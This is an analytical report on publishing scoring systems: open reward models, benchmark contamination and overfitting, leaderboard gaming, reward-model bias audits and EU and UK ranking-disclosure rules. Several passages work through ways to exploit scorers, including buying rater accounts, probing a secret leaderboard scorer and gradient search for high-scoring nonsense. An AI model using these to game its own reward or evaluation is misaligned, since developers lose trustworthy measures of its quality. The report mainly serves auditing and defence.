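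Suppose 80 raters have f_u = 1, 20 have f_u = −1, and μ and i_u add up to 0.2 for everyone. If 90% of the large camp and 10% of the small one find a note helpful, 74% of all raters approve of it. The formula fits these ratings with i_n = 0.3 and f_n = 0.4, so the note stays hidden. A second note that 70% of each camp finds helpful has less support overall, but its i_n is 0.5 and X shows it. (The real calculation also shrinks these values towards zero, which matters most for notes with few ratings.)

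Knowing this rule doesn't help the large camp much. Even if all its members approved of the first note, i_n would only reach 0.35. But an attacker who knows the rule can work out which accounts to acquire. Six additional raters whose history places them in the small camp could get the first note shown by calling it helpful. Nine such raters could hide the second by calling it unhelpful, although they would make up only 8% of all raters.

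*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong et al., 2025) reports simulations in which 5% to 20% of raters could suppress helpful notes that they targeted. Even without an attack, the rule for deciding which notes to show withheld a substantial share of helpful notes because it is sensitive to polarization among raters. The simulations show that such attacks are possible, but not how often they happen on X.

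An attacker's accounts must build up a record of ratings that resembles the other side's before they are useful, and this takes time even if the attacker knows the formula. A reward model has no comparable protection, because it scores a text that the writer controls completely.

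## Open reward models in practice: what developers and auditors did with them

Unlike X, which can revise its formula, developers can't revise a reward model that people have already downloaded. There are now many such models. Lambert could list only about ten open reward models in early 2024. By mid-2025, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) counted 166 reward models on the leaderboard of RewardBench, the first benchmark for comparing them, and most had downloadable weights.

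Other developers have used open reward models to label training data and build further reward models, and researchers have studied what kinds of text the models score highly. The best-documented problems so far involve the public tests that rank reward models, not content producers tailoring their writing to the models.

### What developers published

The Chinese company Skywork AI produced two of the most influential series of open reward models. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes models with 8 and 27 billion parameters, which the company released with the roughly 80,000 pairs of answers used to train them. In July 2025 it released eight more models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. It trained these on 26 million pairs, selected from 40 million gathered from more than 40 public sources.

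Skywork couldn't have people check all 26 million pairs, so fewer than 20 annotators labeled some of them over about nine months, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. AI models then labeled similar pairs, using the human labels as examples, and reward models trained on the results helped to filter the rest. Skywork published the method and the weights, but *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (Zhilin Wang, 2025) reports that Skywork didn't publish the pairs and had no current plans to.

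NVIDIA has released both preference data and reward models. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) published more than 40,000 human-labeled comparisons under a license that permits reuse. In December 2025, NVIDIA released a generative reward model with 235 billion parameters. It reads a conversation and two possible answers, then gives each answer a helpfulness score and the pair a ranking score. NVIDIA used this model to train its Nemotron 3 Nano language model, according to the model card reproduced by FriendliAI (2025). It used a March 2026 version, described in FriendliAI's *Qwen3 Nemotron 235B A22B GenRM 2603* (2026), to train Nemotron 3 Super.

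These releases come close to what the 2023 LessWrong post asked for, because outsiders can examine the scorer that a company used to train a model in public use. They can also optimize for it, but this can't affect a training run that has already finished. It becomes a risk if NVIDIA or someone else reuses the scorer, especially on text from outsiders.

Newer reward models don't quickly replace older ones. Ghazaryan and Dönmez checked Hugging Face downloads in July 2026 for their paper *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). The two most downloaded dedicated reward models among those they studied were an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model and ArmoRM, both from 2024. Downloads don't show what people did with the models, but someone looking for a reward model to game could reasonably expect one that is two years old to still be in use.

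### One reward model labels data for the next

Other developers can come to rely heavily on a public reward model, as Skywork did with ArmoRM in its 2024 data. Most of the pairs came from Magpie, a group of datasets in which AI models wrote both the prompts and the answers. ArmoRM scored five answers to each prompt. The highest-scoring answer became the "chosen" one and the lowest-scoring became the "rejected" one, without a person comparing them.

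ArmoRM supplied the preferences for 59,539 of the 81,973 pairs in the final collection, or 73%. Skywork also ranked the Magpie pairs by their average ArmoRM score and kept only the top 30% in mathematics and in coding and the top 10% of everything else.

While using ArmoRM to select pairs of answers, the Skywork researchers noticed that it often rated answers from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters above answers from Llama models with 70 billion, though they expected the larger models' answers to be better. They subtracted 0.1 from the scores of the smallest model's answers and 0.05 from those of one of the larger models. This changed which pairs they selected, but it couldn't correct a pair in which ArmoRM had preferred the worse answer, because both scores in the pair fell by the same amount.

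The 80,000 pairs became the starting point for Skywork's 2025 series, after some cleaning and verification by annotators. Other developers also built on the pairs. Liu and colleagues (2025) found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data. A mistake in one public reward model can therefore spread to others whose users have never heard of the first. Someone who uses one of these models to check a gain measured on another may also have a less independent check than they think.

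### RewardBench and its training data

*RewardBench* (2024) gives developers a way to compare the dozens of reward models they can choose from. It has 2,985 test items from 23 sources, each with a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. A reward model gets an item right if it scores the better answer higher. The benchmark is therefore also a public scorer, with reward-model developers as the outside actors and people choosing a model as the relying parties.

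RewardBench's creators warned from the start that models might have trained on some of the test material, and that they didn't know how well the results predicted success in training a chatbot. In 2024, they told Skywork that about 5,000 prompts in one Magpie dataset might overlap with the test. They suspected that the Llama model that generated the dataset had trained on those prompts and reproduced them. If so, test material can get into training data without anyone copying it deliberately.

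The RewardBench team's software searches for runs of 7 to 13 words that appear in both a training prompt and a test prompt. Liu and colleagues (2024) ran it on several datasets and found 5,402 overlapping prompts in their own collection, 2,394 in the Nectar dataset and 15,349 in Preference 700K, a widely used collection of about 700,000 pairs. They removed the overlapping Magpie prompts from their collection, which left 445 overlapping prompts from other sources, and retrained both models.

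The scores rose from 92.5% to 93.1% for the smaller model and from 93.8% to 94.3% for the larger one. Removing the remaining overlaps barely changed them further. The overlap evidently hadn't inflated these scores much, perhaps because the training data contained the test's prompts but not its answers. The number of matching prompts is therefore a poor measure of the error in a benchmark score.

A developer can also raise its RewardBench score without any overlap between its training data and the benchmark, by choosing training pairs that favor the same kinds of responses. Skywork filtered its data further and reached 96.8%, but initially withheld the resulting models, partly because it couldn't tell whether they were better or had just overfitted to the benchmark.

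Later tests suggest that this caution was sensible. The table averages each model's scores on six other benchmarks, using results that Liu and colleagues (2025) collected.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Average on six others |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | 80.9 | 62.2 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 94.4 | 60.1 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.4 | 84.0 |

The last three models are within 2 points of each other on RewardBench but 24 points apart on the other benchmarks. On those, QRM-Gemma does slightly worse than a model that trails it by 13.5 points on RewardBench. QRM-Gemma is an extreme case, and across all the models RewardBench scores still correlate positively with scores on the other benchmarks. But once most leading models score above 90%, RewardBench is little help in choosing among them. This is signal degradation, whether developers aimed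 at the test or just built on the same successful data.

### The argument that open tests are dead

Skywork's 2025 results led Zhilin Wang to argue that reward-model tests no longer work if their data is public. An experimental version of Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 14 million additional pairs, beat every earlier open reward model on all seven benchmarks, by large margins on some. Wang found this suspicious because the benchmarks correlate poorly with one another, and because one, JudgeBench, contains hard reasoning problems that a small model scoring an answer in a single step shouldn't do well on.

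Since the training pairs weren't public, Zhilin Wang looked for indirect evidence. JudgeBench's 154 knowledge questions come from an existing exam, but JudgeBench adds an instruction to repeat the answer's letter five times, as in "KKKKK". Removing this instruction and the repeated letters doesn't change the question or the chosen answer, so a model that judges the answers on their merits should do about as well as before.

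| Skywork model (8 billion parameters) | Original questions | Repeated letters removed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, Llama, extra 14 million pairs | 80.5% | 66.9% | 13.6 |
| 2025, Llama | 74.7% | 70.1% | 4.6 |
| 2025, Qwen | 69.5% | 63.6% | 5.9 |
| 2024, first version | 58.5% | 53.0% | 5.5 |
| 2024, cleaned version | 59.7% | 53.9% | 5.8 |

The experimental model lost 21 questions and ended up behind the otherwise similar model without the extra pairs, which lost 7. It seems to have learned something from the extra pairs about JudgeBench's format that had nothing to do with knowledge. The test covers only one part of one benchmark, and it can't show whether benchmark questions had got into the data or whether anyone put them there on purpose. The standard 2025 models lost about as much as the 2024 ones, so the test gives no particular reason to distrust them.

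Skywork had removed training items that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark prompt. The current version of its report adds a stricter check for overlaps as short as five words in both prompts and answers. According to the report, none of the newly flagged items was real contamination. This is evidence against copying, but the check could miss a thorough paraphrase that shares no five-word run with the original. Zhilin Wang had already pointed out this limitation of such matching.

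Better evidence comes from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a test too new to have influenced the data much. It is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions that people had put to chatbots. For most prompts, a model must pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing gives 25% instead of 50%. Models that had done well on the original scored about 20 points lower on the new test.

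The standard Skywork model still came first, with 84.1% against 82.1% for the runner-up. Much of its improvement therefore seems real. Its lead over INF-ORM, the best earlier open model on average, was 7.6 points on this test but 17.4 on RM-Bench, whose questions had been public for longer. Overfitting could explain part of the difference, though the two tests also measure different skills.

Zhilin Wang also argues that developers who publish their training data make it easier for others to find overlaps with a benchmark, while those who publish only weights can game the benchmark with little risk of discovery. If users then choose by score, the more transparent developers lose. Wang compares this to the economist George Akerlof's market for lemons, in which buyers who can't judge quality end up driving good sellers away. Wang may be a rival of Skywork's, since a Zhilin Wang is also first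 author of NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference*, whose reward models had reached 73.7% on JudgeBench shortly before Skywork's results. A rivalry wouldn't change the numbers in the test, which anyone can repeat because the Skywork weights are public.

Researchers have kept using the open benchmarks anyway. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) calls RewardBench close to saturated but keeps it because it is popular, and *RM-OPD* (October 2026) still reports results on both versions of RewardBench. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), however, used only benchmarks released at most a month before its base model, so that the model was unlikely to have been trained on them.

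The top reward model on a leaderboard may be a poor choice for many of the developers who download it, even if nobody has gamed the benchmark. Malik and colleagues found that training a chatbot can go much worse when the reward model comes from a different family of base models than the chatbot does.

### Leaderboards based on people's votes

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, ranks chatbots by the votes of visitors, who compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one. Because people do the scoring, developers have no reward model to download, but they can study past votes, and a good rank brings them publicity. The site therefore offers some evidence of how developers treat a well-known preference target when they can't get the scorer itself.

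*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, reported that some companies could test many versions of a chatbot privately and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good and their measured ratings had a typical error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average, just by luck. New votes after publication would gradually remove this error.

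Developers can gain an advantage on Arena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes, by tuning a chatbot to voters' tastes. In April 2025, Meta announced a high Arena rank for an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had optimized for conversation. The version people could download ranked far lower. The site's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they changed their policies.

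*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) recounts a warning from Singh and colleagues that relying too much on one leaderboard could lead companies to overfit to it without improving the technology. The Llama 4 case supports the worry, and it happened without any published reward model weights. A public reward model trained on Chatbot Arena's votes would make such tuning easier, and data to train one exists, since the PPE benchmark includes 16,000 of the Arena's comparisons.

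### When one scorer is both target and measure

Gehrmann, a researcher at Bloomberg, argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job. Both give generated content a score meant to match people's judgment. Developers use reward models to improve a system and metrics to evaluate it.

Researchers develop reward models and evaluation metrics largely in isolation. Gehrmann analyzed about 10,000 citations per field per year and found that fewer than 10% went from one field to the other. To show the effect of this separation, Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a three-year-old translation metric with 550 million parameters, on the harder translation items in a multilingual version of RewardBench. CometKiwi identified the better translation more often than GPT-4o from English to Chinese (86% against 80%), but much less often from Chinese to English (59% against 77%). On a test of whether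 summaries were faithful to their source, a specially trained metric correlated with human judgments at 0.59, while general language models reached at most 0.50.

Despite these similarities, Gehrmann advises against merging the two fields or using one kind of scorer in place of the other, because of Goodhart's law. Suppose a developer trains a system against a scorer and its average score rises by 3 points. Some of the gain may come from better quality and some from exploiting the scorer's errors. The developer can't separate the two using the same scorer's results, because both count equally towards the 3 points.

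Before reward models became common, researchers trained text generation systems directly on BLEU and ROUGE, metrics that count the words an output shares with a reference text. According to Gehrmann, the systems learned to produce high-scoring text that wasn't fluent. Later metrics that compare meaning instead of words reduced the problem considerably.

Image generation carries the same risk. PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward are public models trained on people's preferences between generated images. Developers train image generators against them and also report their scores as evidence of quality. If a developer trains on PickScore, a higher PickScore mainly confirms that the training worked. A higher ImageReward score is better evidence, but because both scorers learned from similar data, they may share a bias, for example toward bright colors. A comparison by people who didn't contribute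 to the training data would be more convincing. Gehrmann didn't test image scorers, so those results don't show how much of the gains reported with these scorers would hold up in such a comparison.

If most developers optimize for the same public reward model, people who never train on it but use it to compare systems will mostly learn who optimized hardest. Gehrmann warns of a "monoculture" in which everyone optimizes for the same few benchmarks. Using several reward models makes this less likely, provided they don't all derive from the same data, as most of the leading models on RewardBench did.

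Another reason Gehrmann expects the best reward models to remain private is that a company's reward model also reflects its policies, such as which requests its chatbot should refuse. Such a model may do badly on public benchmarks and be of little use elsewhere. If the best models do remain private, the open models that researchers audit may differ systematically from those used to train the most widely used chatbots. NVIDIA's releases are useful partly because they are an exception.

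### Filters for web text

Language model developers also use scorers to decide which web pages to train on, and some of these scorers are public. For example, anyone can download Hugging Face's FineWeb-Edu classifier, which rates pages by educational value, and use it to test a draft. A web publisher who gamed such a filter could harm every developer who relies on it.

None of the works discussed here reports a producer writing pages to pass such a filter, but none was designed to detect one. The practice may be rare because it offers little benefit. A website normally earns nothing when a model trains on its pages, and its owner can't easily find out whether the pages passed the filter. A company that wanted future chatbots to mention its products would have more reason to try, though it might wait a year or more to see any effect.

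One way to test whether producers are writing web pages for a released classifier is to score new pages with it and with a similar unreleased one. If they are, the released classifier's scores should rise faster. A similar rise in both would more likely mean that pages had improved, or that AI writing had made them all resemble what such classifiers favor.

### The best and worst words

Anyone who downloads a reward model can use it to score any text, including answers that no chatbot would give. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this with ten leading open reward models in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They gave each model the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in its vocabulary as the answer. A token is a piece of text such as a word, part of a word or a fragment of computer code. Models based on Google's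 Gemma have a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and models based on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000.

Two models from the same developer gave very different rankings. The one built on Gemma put words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, and mostly slurs and words for violent crime at the bottom. The one built on Llama favored "freedom" and "opportunity", and ranked mostly fragments of code lowest. Both gave some words for minority groups extremely low scores, and the Llama model ranked "homosexuals" close to the bottom.

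The researchers compared the models with people using data from EloEverything, a website where 12,515 users had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and ideas. The correlation between model and human rankings averaged 0.29 (on Kendall's measure, where 1 means identical order), while the correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.55. People ranked "Black people" about 200th out of some 7,500 items, but the models ranked it about 6,600th on average.

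Christian and colleagues suspect that safety training caused this. If words for minority groups appear mostly in hateful answers that annotators rejected, a reward model may learn to penalize the words themselves. The website's users aren't a representative sample, and a one-word answer lacks the context needed to judge whether the word is appropriate. The results are therefore better evidence that these models have learned crude associations than of how they would score an ordinary paragraph about the same groups.

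The models also tended to score common words higher. After the researchers adjusted for how positive or negative each word was, five of the ten models still did this for "greatest" and eight for "worst". A chatbot trained against such a reward model might become blander, though the researchers didn't train one.

Trying every possible answer is impractical beyond one token, so the researchers used the reward model's weights to search for longer answers. Their method, a modified version of the Greedy Coordinate Gradient algorithm, calculates which token replacements are likely to change the score most, tries some of them and repeats. The Gemma-based model gave the single word "LOVE" a score of 4.56, and a score of 9.05 when the search put the asterisks that mark bold type on either side of it. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap predicts that people would choose the version with asterisks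 about 99% of the time.

Longer searches for "the best thing ever" produced high-scoring nonsense, including "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" An auditor can use such results to expose a fault that a content producer can exploit with the same method. The producer may gain less, however, because a page of such text would put off human readers.

### Where a reward model's values come from

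Christian, Thompson and colleagues investigated why the choice between Gemma and Llama mattered so much in a follow-up paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026). They used lists of words that psychologists associate with "agency", such as success and skill, or with "communion", such as love and friendship. Across 27 positive versions of the question, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words relatively higher and Gemma-based ones ranked communion words relatively higher. On average, the ten top-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based ones. In 27 negative versions, such as those asking for the worst thing ever, Llama-based models instead ranked communion words relatively higher and Gemma-based ones ranked agency words relatively higher.

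The researchers then looked for the same difference in the language models from which developers had built the reward models. If p is the probability that one language model gives a word as its answer and q is the probability that another does, they compared the two with

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

The first factor keeps out words that neither model would use, and the second shows which model favors the word. If p is 0.1 and q is 0.3, the score is 0.22. If p is one in a billion and q is a hundred times larger, the logarithms differ by more than in the first example, but the score is close to zero.

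With a small Gemma model as p and a small Llama model as q, "Freedom" had the highest score (0.50) and "Love" one of the lowest (−0.39). "Freedom" beat "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models tested. The difference therefore existed before anyone trained a reward model on human preferences.

Finally, they trained their own reward models from both families on identical preference data, including Skywork's published pairs. The difference persisted and was hard to remove with more data. A developer who downloads a reward model to learn what people prefer therefore also gets some of its base model's tendencies, which neither the annotators nor the developer chose.

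### Social bias and good formatting

Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested 27 models with pairs of texts and examined five leading reward models in more depth. In one test, a short context was followed by either a stereotypical or an anti-stereotypical continuation. In another, only the gender of a pronoun changed. If a reward model consistently scores one version higher, a chatbot trained with it may learn the same preference.

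The leading models favored the anti-stereotypical text for race and religion but the stereotypical text for gender and profession. A single average could make such a model look neutral because the opposite biases cancel out. Models with higher RewardBench scores tended to avoid racial stereotypes more (a correlation of 0.56 across 24 models), but the correlation for gender stereotypes was −0.37. Choosing a reward model by its benchmark rank would therefore give little protection against gender bias.

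The audit also shows that such tests can easily mislead. One leading model chose the morally acceptable text in only 39% of one set of pairs, worse than guessing. When the researchers changed the prompt to say what kind of answer they wanted, it chose correctly 99.6% of the time. They attributed the poor result to how they had posed the question, not to the model's ethical judgment.

Other tests concern presentation. RM-Bench tests whether reward models score a correct answer above an incorrect one, and varies which of the two has the more attractive style. The table gives the accuracy that Liu and colleagues (2025) report.

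| Reward model | Better style on the correct answer | Equal style | Better style on the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 (2024) | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (2024) | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (2025) | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |

On RM-Bench, the 2024 Skywork model picked the wrong answer more than half the time when that answer was better presented. A content producer who knew this could score higher by adding headings and bold type instead of checking facts. The newer model makes this mistake much less often. But many people still use reward models from 2024, and some of the improvement may not carry over to other text because RM-Bench's questions are public.

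### Which audits needed the weights

All these audits used downloaded models, but some of them could have worked with an API that returned only scores.

| Audit | Access it requires |
|---|---|
| Stereotypes, pronouns and style | Scores for prepared texts |
| Ranking of every one-token answer | A very large number of scores, and the list of tokens |
| Search for longer high-scoring answers | Weights, to calculate useful replacements |
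| Tracing values to the base model | The base model's probabilities for each word |
| Testing whether more data removes a bias | The base models and preference data, to train new reward models |

The stereotype and pronoun tests of Ghazaryan and Dönmez need only about 7,000 scores per model, which an API could easily supply. Scoring every token in Gemma's vocabulary for a single question takes about 36 times as many. That is still feasible, but a company might block the requests because it mistakes them for an attempt to copy or game the reward model. Researchers could therefore have found most of the known biases in open reward models without the weights, if the owner had been willing to answer enough requests.

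Weights have other advantages for auditors. A downloaded model doesn't change, so other researchers can repeat a test exactly, and its owner can't withdraw access after an embarrassing result. Auditors can also use the weights to search for strange high-scoring text, which is the audit most useful to someone who wants to game the scorer. To trace the cause of a bias, the researchers also had to compare base models and train new reward models on published data.

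The audits measured faults but didn't test whether publishing them led developers to correct them. Skywork made the clearest correction. After overlapping prompts were found in its 2024 data, the company removed them and released retrained models. The RewardBench team could identify the source of the problem because Skywork had published its training pairs. In 2025, Zhilin Wang had only a model's weights to examine and could show that the model depended on five repeated letters, but not how that dependence arose.

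## Rules and designs for disclosing part of a scoring system

The owner of a scorer has options between publishing its weights and publishing nothing. Regulators in the EU and the UK require search engines to explain their ranking in outline, but let them withhold details that would help people manipulate the results. An owner can also keep a second scorer secret, replace the scorer regularly or open it only to approved researchers. No experiment seems to have compared all these options, and the evidence for each comes from a different setting.

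### Main parameters in EU law

In 2019, the European Union adopted its platform-to-business (P2B) regulation to protect firms that depend on online marketplaces and search engines. Article 5 requires search engines to publish a plain-language description of the main ranking parameters and their relative importance, and to keep it up to date. Marketplaces must put similar information in their terms and conditions. Both must also explain any ways businesses can pay to influence their rank.

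Companies don't have to disclose their algorithms, or any information that would "with reasonable certainty" let someone deceive or harm consumers by manipulating search results. Under the regulation's preamble, however, they can't cite commercial interests to withhold the main parameters, and they must base their description of those parameters on actual data about how much each one matters. The European Commission's guidelines on Article 5 aren't legally binding, as Search Engine Land's *New EU regulations compel more transparency for search rankings* notes.

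The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* lists repeal of the P2B Regulation among the Commission's plans for simplifying EU digital law. Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, notes that the Digital Markets Act takes its definitions of services such as search engines from P2B, so legislators would have to amend the Act first. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the member states agreed on their negotiating position on the omnibus in October 2026 and still had to negotiate with the Parliament.

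Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies a similar idea to platforms that recommend content, such as X. A platform must set out in its terms and conditions the main parameters of its recommender system, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance, and any options users have to change those parameters. Article 27 has no manipulation exception of its own, but it requires much less than X chose to publish in August 2026, when it released its working weights.

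### Britain's notice periods for Google

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can impose rules on individual companies that it designates as having "strategic market status", and it designated Google's search service in October 2025. Publishers had complained that unexplained ranking changes were expensive. The CMA's *Consultation* (2026) reports one search company's estimate that dealing with a complex update can take 500 to 1,000 hours of staff time or more. One publisher spent about £100,000 a year on tools for working out how Google ranks pages. These firms wanted a rule, so their figures may be too high. But they illustrate that when a ranking rule is secret, honest publishers also have to pay to infer it.

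The CMA's *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, issued on June 17, 2026, requires Google to publish "sufficient information" about how it ranks unpaid results, including those in its AI features, and to announce two kinds of change in advance:

- Google must give at least 30 business days' notice, or about six weeks, if publishers can do something to avoid or reduce the effect on their ranking. The CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), which sets out the reasons for the decision, gives the example of Google's policy against sites that host another firm's content so that it benefits from the host's good ranking.
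- Google must give at least 15 business days' notice if publishers can't take any specific step, but rankings may shift significantly and Google can explain what is changing and why. The CMA's examples include Google's introduction of BERT, a language model that helps it interpret searches.

The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in Relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* call for Google to disclose the aim of a change to an important ranking criterion, but not the proxy signals it uses to calculate scores. Google doesn't have to announce minor improvements, and it made more than 4,500 changes to its search service in 2023. According to the CMA's short summary of the rule, *Fair ranking conduct requirement*, Google has until December 17, 2026 to comply, so there is no record yet of how well the rule works.

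### Google's objections and the CMA's answer

In its *Response to CMA Consultation on Proposed Search Conduct Requirements* (2026), Google objected that disclosing ranking details would help websites manipulate its results, expose users to more spam, scams and malware, and let competitors copy its work. It also argued that disclosure would be impractical because ranking relies on many algorithms that keep changing. As an example of manipulation, Google cited the trade in links that raise PageRank, a practice it counters with secret signals. It also quoted the CMA, which had written in 2020 that content providers would "game" the algorithm if its logic were widely known.

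The CMA accepted much of this.

| What Google asked for | What the CMA decided |
|---|---|
| An exemption, in the rule itself, for information that could lead to manipulation | An exemption in the interpretative notes, for announcements of changes |
| No duty to name the publishers a change would affect, because this would show spammers what Google detects | Google should describe the types of publisher, where possible |
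| Fifteen business days' notice, instead of the proposed 30, for changes that publishers can't act on | Accepted |
| An audit led by Google instead of an independent one | An implementation plan from Google, with outside reports possible later |

Google had warned that long notice periods could delay protection against spam and malware. The CMA replied that extra notice is of limited use to publishers who can't act on it, and that it also wanted to avoid delaying improvements for users. Google thought 30 business days was ample for changes that publishers can act on. It had recently given two months' notice before penalizing sites that interfere with the browser's back button. Such notice probably does little harm, because spammers learn which practice Google will penalize but not how Google detects it.

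The British exemption covers information that "could lead to" manipulation, so it is broader than the European one in P2B, which covers only information that would enable manipulation with reasonable certainty. Under the interpretative notes, Google must tell the CMA what it left out and why if it withholds commercial information about a change, but not if it withholds information to prevent manipulation. The CMA could still use its legal powers to ask. Bekavac and Mayer objected to the gaps in X's code on similar grounds.

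In its published reasoning on manipulation, the CMA offers arguments but doesn't measure how much gaming a particular disclosure would cause. The rule therefore reflects the regulator's judgment of the right balance after hearing from Google and publishers, but isn't independent evidence that this judgment is correct.

### Whether these rules reach reward models

None of these rules requires a company to publish a reward model, or even to describe one that it uses only for training. P2B covers the ranking of search results and of goods and services for sale, Article 27 covers recommendations on online platforms, and the British rule covers only Google's search service. A developer who uses a reward model to choose training data from the web falls outside all three, even though the result might matter a lot to publishers.

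The rules could apply to a reward model indirectly. If Google used one to rank the sources in its AI answers, the CMA would expect it to explain the criteria, whatever kind of model applied them. P2B's definition of ranking likewise applies "irrespective of the technological means used". Even then, Google could keep the weights secret. The EU's AI Act comes somewhat closer to covering reward models directly, since it requires developers of many general-purpose models to document what a model is designed to optimize for. Developers must give that documentation to regulators who ask for it, but they don't have to publish it.

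### Publishing criteria but not weights

Suppose Google favors product reviews by people who have used the product, and detects them partly by counting original photographs. Under the CMA's approach, Google would announce the aim but not that it counts photographs. A publisher who knows only the aim can respond by testing more products, while one who also knows about the photographs can order the product, take a few pictures and return it unused.

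The field experiment in Kenya provides the best evidence for this design, because the participants who didn't see the formula still knew the target. Their attempts to game the standard rule barely raised its error, but the error rose much more when participants saw the formula. The experiment provides little evidence, however, about publishers who can keep trying for years.

With this design, outsiders can't fully check how the scorer behaves. The published criteria may include accuracy, for example, but outsiders can't find out whether the scorer actually rewards length. The criteria can also be incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues found that training a model to satisfy an incomplete list made its answers worse in other respects, even with a strong judge. An owner that publishes criteria therefore needs to test what happens when people follow them in good faith, as well as when they try to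 cheat.

### A held-out scorer and how it leaks

An owner can release one scorer for other developers to train with and keep another secret for testing, as a commenter on LessWrong suggested in 2023. If a chatbot's score rises on both, its answers have probably improved, but if it rises only on the public scorer, the developer has probably exploited that scorer's errors.

The check works only if the two scorers make different mistakes, and in the training experiments some exploits carried over from one judge to another. A held-out scorer should therefore have a different base model and different training data, which makes it more expensive to build. People who rely on its results also have to trust its owner, because they can't inspect the scorer themselves.

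Each published result reveals a little about the secret scorer. Suppose a leaderboard has 1,000 public prompts, and a developer has two equally good draft answers to each. The secret scorer rates one draft in each pair slightly higher. The developer submits one draft per prompt, and the leaderboard reports the percentage of prompts for which the developer submitted the higher-rated draft. Choosing at random should give a result of about 50%.

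The developer can swap a single draft, resubmit and see whether the score rises or falls by 0.1 points. Each swap reveals one preference. Alternatively, the developer can submit many random selections, reverse every choice in those that score below 50%, and then choose each draft by majority vote across all the selections. If k is the number of selections and N the number of prompts, this second method is expected to score about

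$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi N}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50% and 1 into 84%.

| Submissions | Score after swapping one draft at a time | Score after voting on random selections |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 53% |
| 100 | 55% | 60% |
| 400 | 70% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 79% |

The developer's answers are no better at the end than at the start. Limiting submissions considerably slows the rise in its score. At one submission a week, a developer using voting would reach only about 57% after a year. With ten accounts it could get above 70%, so the limit has to apply to each organization, not each account. The owner can also round reported scores to the nearest whole percent, which usually hides the effect of a single swap. Rounding is much less effective against voting, because the scores of random selections typically differ from 50% by about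 1.6 points. A stronger defense is to report running scores on half the prompts and determine the final ranking from the other half, which the owner scores only once.

These measures protect the scorer's idiosyncratic preferences much better than its general biases. If the secret scorer prefers the longer draft on 65% of the prompts, a developer who submits all the longer drafts will score 65% on the first attempt. Random selections almost never score that high, so one submission reveals the bias, which the developer can then exploit on the final prompts too. Submission limits therefore can't replace a search for such biases before the owner starts using the scorer.

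### Replacing scorers and releasing old ones

An owner can also replace or retrain its scorer so that exploits stop working. If outsiders need four weeks to learn to exploit each new scorer, they can exploit it two-thirds of the time when the owner replaces it every twelve weeks, but only a fifth of the time when the owner replaces it every five.

The best evidence that updating a scoring system helps for a while is the temporary drops in spam that Bevendorff and colleagues saw after Google's updates. However, simulations by Björkegren and colleagues showed that retraining isn't guaranteed to keep helping.

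Frequent replacement makes scores hard to compare over time and forces honest producers to keep adapting, which is the expense that British publishers complained about. Mandatory notice also slows replacement down. A related P2B rule usually requires marketplaces to give businesses at least 15 days' notice of changes to their terms, but lets them skip this to deal with an unforeseen and imminent danger from spam, malware or fraud. Replacement is less effective for a public reward model, because people keep using their old copies.

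With delayed release, the owner publishes a scorer only after retiring it. Auditors can then examine the actual scorer, but too late to affect the decisions made with it. NVIDIA's reward models come close to the best case of delayed release for the training runs already completed with them.

Delaying disclosure offers less protection if the new scorer resembles the old one. A creator who relied on X's 2023 weights in August 2026 would have overestimated how much replies counted, but would still have known that replies counted for more than likes. Before relying on delay, an owner should test whether texts that exploit the retired scorer also score well on its replacement.

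### Several scorers and random checks

If an owner uses several scorers and accepts only texts that all of them approve, an outside actor has to exploit every scorer to get a bad text accepted. Suppose each of three scorers wrongly passes 10% of bad pages. If their errors are independent, only 0.1% of bad pages pass all three. But if half of each scorer's errors come from training data they share, about 5% pass, half as many as with one scorer. Requiring unanimous approval also rejects more good pages. If each scorer independently rejects 10% of them, 27% fail at least one.

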